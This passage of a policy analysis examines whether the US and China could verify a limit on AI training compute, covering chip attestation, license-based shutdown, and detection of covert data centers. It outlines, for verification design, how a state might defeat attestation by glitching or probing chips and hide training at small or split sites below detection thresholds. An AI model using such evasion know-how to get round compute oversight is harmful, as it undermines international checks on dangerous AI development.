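New chips would also take years to replace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to put a guarantee processor into all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034.

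### Legacy chips

Those dates are too optimistic for a strict agreement, because old chips can be used to violate it even when they are no longer competitive. In 2034, a thousand H100s will still be able to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a month, if that many still work.

Firmware updates could add new functions to some legacy chips. Governments could compel owners to install an update, or make warranties and permission to buy more chips depend on it. The owner would then have the chip attest that it had raised its minimum firmware version, to show that the old firmware no longer works. This works only if the chip's protection against rolling back to older firmware is secure, which is in doubt for the H100. The manufacturer would also have to sign the update, so the United States could not write one for Huawei's chips.

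Another option is to add hardware. Petrie and Aarne favor replacing the network card, which handles traffic between a server and the rest of the data center, with one that contains a guarantee processor. Owners can already buy these cards from several manufacturers, and the AI chip needs no changes. But data that chips exchange inside the same server doesn't pass through the card, and an owner could remove the card unless the server had seals or an enclosure. If neither remedy works for a chip, it would have to stay under ordinary inspection or be switched off.

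### A state with the chips in its hands

A state can take its chips to a laboratory and work on them for months. It can briefly change the voltage while secure boot checks the firmware's signature, which may make the chip accept unsigned firmware. It can also edit the circuits with an ion beam or probe them for keys. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they do not know the cost per chip.

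Existing attestation was not designed for such an opponent. Nvidia does not claim that it withstands sophisticated physical attacks, and *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting to properties of AI models, assumes that the H100's hardware can be trusted. In October 2025, researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted attestation keys from Intel processors and showed that this also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the server's processor.

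Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips do not scale, because even a state could not afford to edit thousands of them. Whether this holds depends on the compute limit. If a laboratory needs a day to unlock each chip, ten laboratories would take almost three years to unlock 10,000 chips, the scale that Petrie's off-switches are meant to protect against. But they could unlock 1,000 in 100 days, enough to complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in another month.

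As with other inspection equipment, the main remedy is to make tampering visible. Inspectors could use seals and cameras, and open a random sample of chips to look for damage. Independent measurements would also help, because a state that falsified a chip's counter would have to make the building's power readings match.

### Hidden access by the manufacturer

A manufacturer could compromise many chips at once by hiding a weakness in their design, keeping copies of their keys, or signing a special version of the firmware that reports false counts. If the manufacturer's own government were cheating, the attestation could still look valid. The other side would worry about spying or sabotage, as Chinese regulators did when they summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip.

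Publishing the design lets both sides search for weaknesses. Publication is more realistic for a guarantee processor than for a whole AI chip, because the processor is simpler and contains fewer trade secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from open designs such as OpenTitan. But the factory might not follow the published design, so inspectors would need to take apart a random sample of chips and compare the circuits with the plans.

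Such sampling destroys the chips. If one chip in 100 had an altered circuit, inspectors would need to examine about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one, by the same formula as for fake servers. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, this would cost $9 million to $12 million. If only one in 1,000 were altered, it would cost about ten times as much. Destroying separate guarantee processors instead would cost much less.

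The two sides could also share the manufacturing. Each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same checks and compare results. The device would accept the majority result, so a single compromised processor could not change the outcome. The United States and China could each supply one processor, but they would have to agree on who makes the third. Alternatively, they could jointly supervise one plant that makes only these processors.

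### The danger of remote shutdown

If a chip needs a license to run, whoever issues its licenses can shut it down by withholding the next license. During a crisis, a government with that power could stop a rival's hospitals and businesses, as well as its military, from using AI. Destroying every copy of the signing key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it, and a thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licenses.

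Petrie would address the last two by keeping backups of the key in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license. Requiring several signatures also prevents one government from changing the rules alone, but it works badly with only two parties. If the United States and China must both sign, either can shut down the other's chips, and if one signature is enough, each can license its own violations. Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid both problems, provided that neither country could control the other three signatories.

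Longer licenses would give governments more time to resolve a dispute or restore a broken connection, but they would also give a cheating state more time. With 90-day licenses, 10,000 H100s could complete about 30 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the licenses expired. An agreement could instead guarantee that chips keep some minimum function without a license, such as running slowly. Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could repair a flaw in that minimum function without the owner's cooperation.

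The tamper response creates a similar risk, because anyone who could trigger it remotely could destroy the chips. The flexHEG proposal therefore keeps this mechanism physically separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to activate it from outside.

Governments can avoid most of these dangers by using the chips only for verification. The owner would decide whether to send each report, and other states would treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection. This setup would not give any state a new power to switch off another's computers, so it is probably the version of FlexHEGs that rivals would accept most easily. But a state could still finish a forbidden training run while others decided how to respond to the missing reports.

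## Combining the methods against a hidden program

A state that builds a covert data center has to evade every method at once for years. But the methods may all fail for the same reason, and they produce false alarms that take time to check.

### One covert facility from purchase to operation

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, but wants a secret facility with 10,000 H100s. The site would use about 16 MW and could finish a forbidden run in about three days.

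| Stage | What the state has to do | What others might notice | What they could check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Get 10,000 chips, plus cooling and electrical equipment for 16 MW | Dies missing from a factory; payments of $300 million to $400 million; an odd order for chillers | Where the equipment went |
| Construction | Put up or convert a building and connect it to power | Cleared land; too much cooling for the size of the building | Electricity records for the nearest substation |
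| Staffing | Recruit perhaps 200 people | Specialists who drop out of public view; a report from an insider | Where the staff work |
| Operation | Run the chips day and night | Heat and a steady 16 MW load | The building itself, through a challenge inspection |

The state's safest source of chips is its own stock. If it leaves 10,000 chips off the register when the agreement begins, there is no new purchase or shipment for anyone to notice. The national balance sheet would not reveal the omission either, because its margin of error is far larger than 10,000 chips.

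The state would still need to equip the building. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data center suppliers for their records, because data centers contain many specialized parts besides chips. Suppose a manufacturer reports that a food company has ordered fifteen large chillers for a cold-storage warehouse. The order narrows the search from the whole country to one province, though it isn't proof of a data center, since such warehouses do need chillers. Analysts find eight new buildings in the province with cooling equipment of about the right size, and one looks too small to need that much cooling. An intelligence service can then try to get that building's electricity records and look for someone who has worked there. If a technician describes racks of AI chips and the records show a steady 16 MW, the inspecting party has a good case for an inspection.

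Evading one verification method can expose a hidden program to another. For example, a state might secretly alter its chips' design to send inspectors false reports. A hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing design normally leaves a paper trail and requires several layers of approval. Even if the altered chips deceived inspectors, many employees would know about the change and could report it.

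### Adding up the chances

Suppose three methods have yearly chances of 50%, 40% and 30% of finding the facility. These numbers are only illustrations. If the methods succeed or fail independently, then:

*chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7) = 79%*

In practice, the detection methods will not be fully independent. A remote underground site with its own generators and a staff who cannot leave would be hard to find by satellite, through electricity records or through informants. If the two weaker methods succeed only when the strongest one does, they add nothing, and the combined chance of detection is the strongest method's 50%.

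Most cases will fall in between. The table assumes some chance that the state has hidden the site so well that no method will ever find it. Each method's average chance of finding the site in the first year is still 50%, 40% or 30%.

| Chance that no method can work | Found within one year | Within two years | Within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| 25% | 68% | 74% | 75% |
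| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Watching for longer helps a lot in the first row but very little in the others. The total can also exceed 79% if the methods tend to fail in different circumstances, for instance because hiding from satellites requires more workers who might talk.

The state also chooses how to cheat. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of forbidden runs at declared data centers but only 50% at covert ones. A state that wants to avoid discovery will use a covert site, so the agreement's effective detection rate is 50%. Baker and colleagues argue that, in general, the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance in the area where detection is weakest, with exceptions such as when the safest way to cheat costs too much.

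A state could also split a forbidden run evenly between a declared site and a covert one. Baker and colleagues would therefore have inspectors look for violations half as large as the limit in each place.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that finding hidden sites decides whether verification succeeds, but they warn that progress on it may be harder than on tracking new chips or monitoring known ones. The importance of the task therefore doesn't mean that all the research money should go to it.

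### False alarms and lost time

More methods also mean more false alarms. Suppose a country has 1,000 innocent sites that use at least 10 MW, and each of the three methods wrongly flags 1% of them a year. The inspecting party has to decide how many methods must agree before it acts:

| Methods that must agree | Chance of flagging the hidden site in a year | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 79% | About 30 a year |
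| At least two | 35% | About one every three years |
| All three | 6% | About one in 1,000 years |

Thirty false alarms a year would be too many for the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which allows at most 20 challenge inspections. Requiring two methods to flag the same site almost eliminates false alarms but also misses most hidden sites. The last two rows also understate false alarms, because a cryptocurrency mine can look suspicious in both satellite images and electricity records.

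States would do better to follow up a first alarm with a more detailed remote check, and request an inspection only if the site still looks suspicious. If this second check recognizes 90% of hidden sites and clears 90% of innocent ones, the chance of identifying the hidden facility is 71%, with about three false alarms a year.

Smaller sites would pose a much harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centers worldwide use more than 1 MW, not counting hospitals and factories that look similar.

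Confirming an alarm also takes time. Suppose construction takes 20 months and the chance of an alarm is 79% a year throughout. The chance of an alarm before the site opens is then 93%. If confirmation takes six months, the alarm has to come in the first 14 months to be confirmed before opening, and the chance of that is 84%. But a data center may be hard to distinguish from other buildings until late in construction. If there is nothing to notice until the last six months, the chance of an alarm before opening is 54%, and no alarm could be confirmed in time.

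After the site opens, 10,000 H100s could complete about ten runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, or one of 10²⁵, in each month that checking takes. A 10²⁷ FLOP run would take the same chips nearly eight years, so a few months of delay would matter much less under the highest of the proposed limits.

An inspecting party can respond before it is certain of a violation. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity: asking for clarification, investigating a particular concern, demanding more intrusive monitoring, asking the state to pause some of its chips, and imposing partial penalties. A pause is especially useful because it stops the computation while inspectors check. At a site that the state says is a warehouse, the equivalent would be cutting the power. That would do little harm if the warehouse was empty but a lot if it was full of frozen food.

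Even after finding the chips, inspectors may not know whether the government or a company hid them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government should notice a large site sooner than foreigners would, so its failure to report one would be evidence that it was involved.

### What size of facility can stay hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten's main finding is that facilities get much harder to find as they get smaller. If nobody is trying to hide them, facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection weakens sharply below that. If a state is actively hiding a facility, a search cannot rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

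| H100-equivalents | If nobody is hiding it | If a state is hiding it | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Hard to hide, but cannot be ruled out | 7 hours | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Much harder to detect | Harder still | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | Nothing distinctive outside | Nothing distinctive outside | 290 days | 7.9 years |

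"Cannot be ruled out" could describe a site with a 1% chance of staying hidden or one with a 90% chance. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is very uncertain what a state could achieve through concealment, and the 10,000 figure is based mainly on the satellite experiment that missed four small sites.

Their analysis also assumes that the rest of the agreement works, so that inspectors can track every new chip and monitor every known one. It does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after someone found a violation. It covers only AI chips, although Harack and colleagues point out that the most powerful consumer graphics processors are nearly as capable, so an agreement might have to regulate them or limit their usefulness for AI.

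### Why smaller facilities will matter

The facility needed for a given AI capability is shrinking as algorithms and chips improve. The table combines the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that MIRI cites with the fall in power per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI's figures imply for Google's Omaha site, from 1.2 kW in 2026 to 0.44 kW in 2028. It starts from a capability that 10,000 H100-equivalents can reach in a month today:

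| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents needed | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 |
| Facility power with today's chips | 16 MW | 5.2 MW | 1.7 MW |
| Facility power with the newest chips | 16 MW | 3.1 MW | 0.6 MW |

At these rates, the facility's power use would fall below 10 MW, roughly the limit of reliable satellite detection, in about five months, even without better chips. In two years, the facility could use no more power than a large supermarket.

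These rates are uncertain, and an agreement could slow both trends. If it restricted research, algorithms would probably improve more slowly. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a state that had hidden older ones could not easily replace them.

Baker and colleagues think that no agreement can indefinitely prevent violations that need only a fixed amount of computing. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. Governments that needed more time could restrict chip production or expensive experiments with algorithms, but this would be costly.

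A state could also divide its chips among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each would each use about 1.6 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably find. The sites would have to share updates to the model as they trained it. If the model had 100 billion weights and the sites exchanged 200 gigabytes once an hour, each would need a connection of about 450 megabits per second, which many ordinary businesses have. Training well with so few exchanges is harder. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will manage this with little loss of efficiency, but they describe the assumption as pessimistic.

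More sites also give the inspecting party more chances to find one. If a single large site has a 50% yearly chance of discovery, dividing it into ten lowers the chance that inspectors find any site only if each small site has less than about a 7% chance of discovery. Inspectors who found one might also trace the others through shared suppliers or network connections. But the state would lose only a tenth of its chips with each site discovered. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs to remain useful even if a state trains models on thousands of consumer devices, because the state would need many accomplices.

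### What three reports conclude

Three recent reports examine whether states could verify an AI agreement:

| Report | Overall conclusion | Preparation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers of verification could eventually give states confidence | Little for methods that rely on people; substantial research for the technical ones |
| Harack and colleagues | States cannot yet verify rules on data center computation, but could in future | Five years of serious effort |
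| Shih and colleagues | Three approaches could complement each other | More research, testing and consultation |

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover every kind of violation, so that the others can compensate if one fails. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence could start soonest, although their effectiveness is unclear. A state could probably get around the technical layers until research has progressed much further. Precise measurements might also require a sensor or network tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of devices.

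Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements to the six methods, because a state could evade them by hiding a site well or spreading its chips around. Their approach would therefore rely mostly on insiders, intelligence services and chip tracking against the covert facility in the example.

Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which training across small sites is efficient, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work. They still expect five years of serious effort to be enough to verify rules on data center computation. Monitoring devices outside the chips might be ready after several months of focused work, while new functions inside chips would take several years. The two sides would also need to jointly build and guard a neutral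 data center for testing confidential models and code.

This optimism applies mainly to data centers that inspectors know about. For undeclared ones, Harack and colleagues rely on satellites and intelligence work to limit how much a state can hide. They also find that detailed rules on AI weapons would be difficult to verify even after five years, which is discouraging for Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in military decisions.

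The most recent report, which Shih and colleagues published on 24 November 2026, has American, Chinese and other authors. It divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and says that the available methods vary in maturity. It does not claim to have found arrangements that both the United States and China would accept. The report commits neither government, but it shows that researchers from both countries can discuss the problem in the same terms.

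Scher and colleagues are more confident. They believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, although advances in AI could weaken it. Their confidence is compatible with the view that rules on data center computation are not yet verifiable, because the draft can fall back on switching chips off when inspectors cannot verify how the chips are used. Harack and colleagues want the chips to keep running, even on secret work, which requires technology that is not ready.

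The five years of serious effort have probably not begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the technology's developers as a small group of engineers.

### Is Chinese compliance verifiable?

David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that it would be impossible to verify whether China kept a promise about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War's nuclear rivalry.

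Sacks is partly right about the present. States cannot yet verify rules on what data centers compute without switching chips off, and nobody can rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. But he goes too far if he means that verification can never work. Baker et al. and Harack et al. both expect verification of large-scale AI development to become possible if governments invest in it. The limit also matters, because a higher one gives other states more time to find a hidden site.

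AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that inspectors with access to data centers, laboratories and staff could make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide, just as it is hard for a plane to take off from an airport without the control tower noticing. That may be true at sites the inspectors can enter, but they can't inspect a covert facility they don't know about.

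Tests could settle some of these technical disagreements. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programs and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A government could also hide a small data center in its own country and see whether its intelligence services find it. One success or failure would not prove much, but a series of tests would give better estimates than the invented 50%, 40% and 30%.

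A method that works in a trial is still useless if one side will not allow it, and no test can show whether China would admit foreign inspectors or let them install equipment. The United States might also refuse, since its companies already restrict what American evaluators may see. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists access separately from verification among the concerns that could disrupt talks between the two countries.

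The two governments distrust each other, which affects whether they will negotiate at all. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. According to the Associated Press, Sacks said China had "already rejected" slowing down. Good verification would reduce the need for trust, but each government would still have to trust the equipment and believe that the other would answer its suspicions honestly.

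Even if both sides agreed on the chance of detection, they could disagree about whether it was high enough. If the chance is 50%, a state gains on average by cheating when the benefit of success is greater than the harm from discovery. If it is 79%, the benefit has to be about 3.8 times the harm. A 79% chance might deter a state that expects only a modest advantage, but not one that thinks a secret model would let it dominate its rivals.

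How much risk of cheating to accept also depends on how dangerous AI seems. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said fears about AI were "becoming a panic." Someone who agrees has little reason to join an agreement that others might cheat on, but someone who expects a catastrophe may prefer an imperfect agreement to none.

The risk also depends on how far a cheating state could get. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. If American companies stopped improving their models, a covert Chinese project would have fewer advances to copy. Missing a violation for a few months might then be less dangerous than Sacks fears. But the estimate is based on known companies,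 so it may not apply to a secret project.

In practice, Sacks does not seem to require verification for every agreement. In May he cited as a success the 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*. That promise would be at least as hard for outsiders to check as a limit on training.
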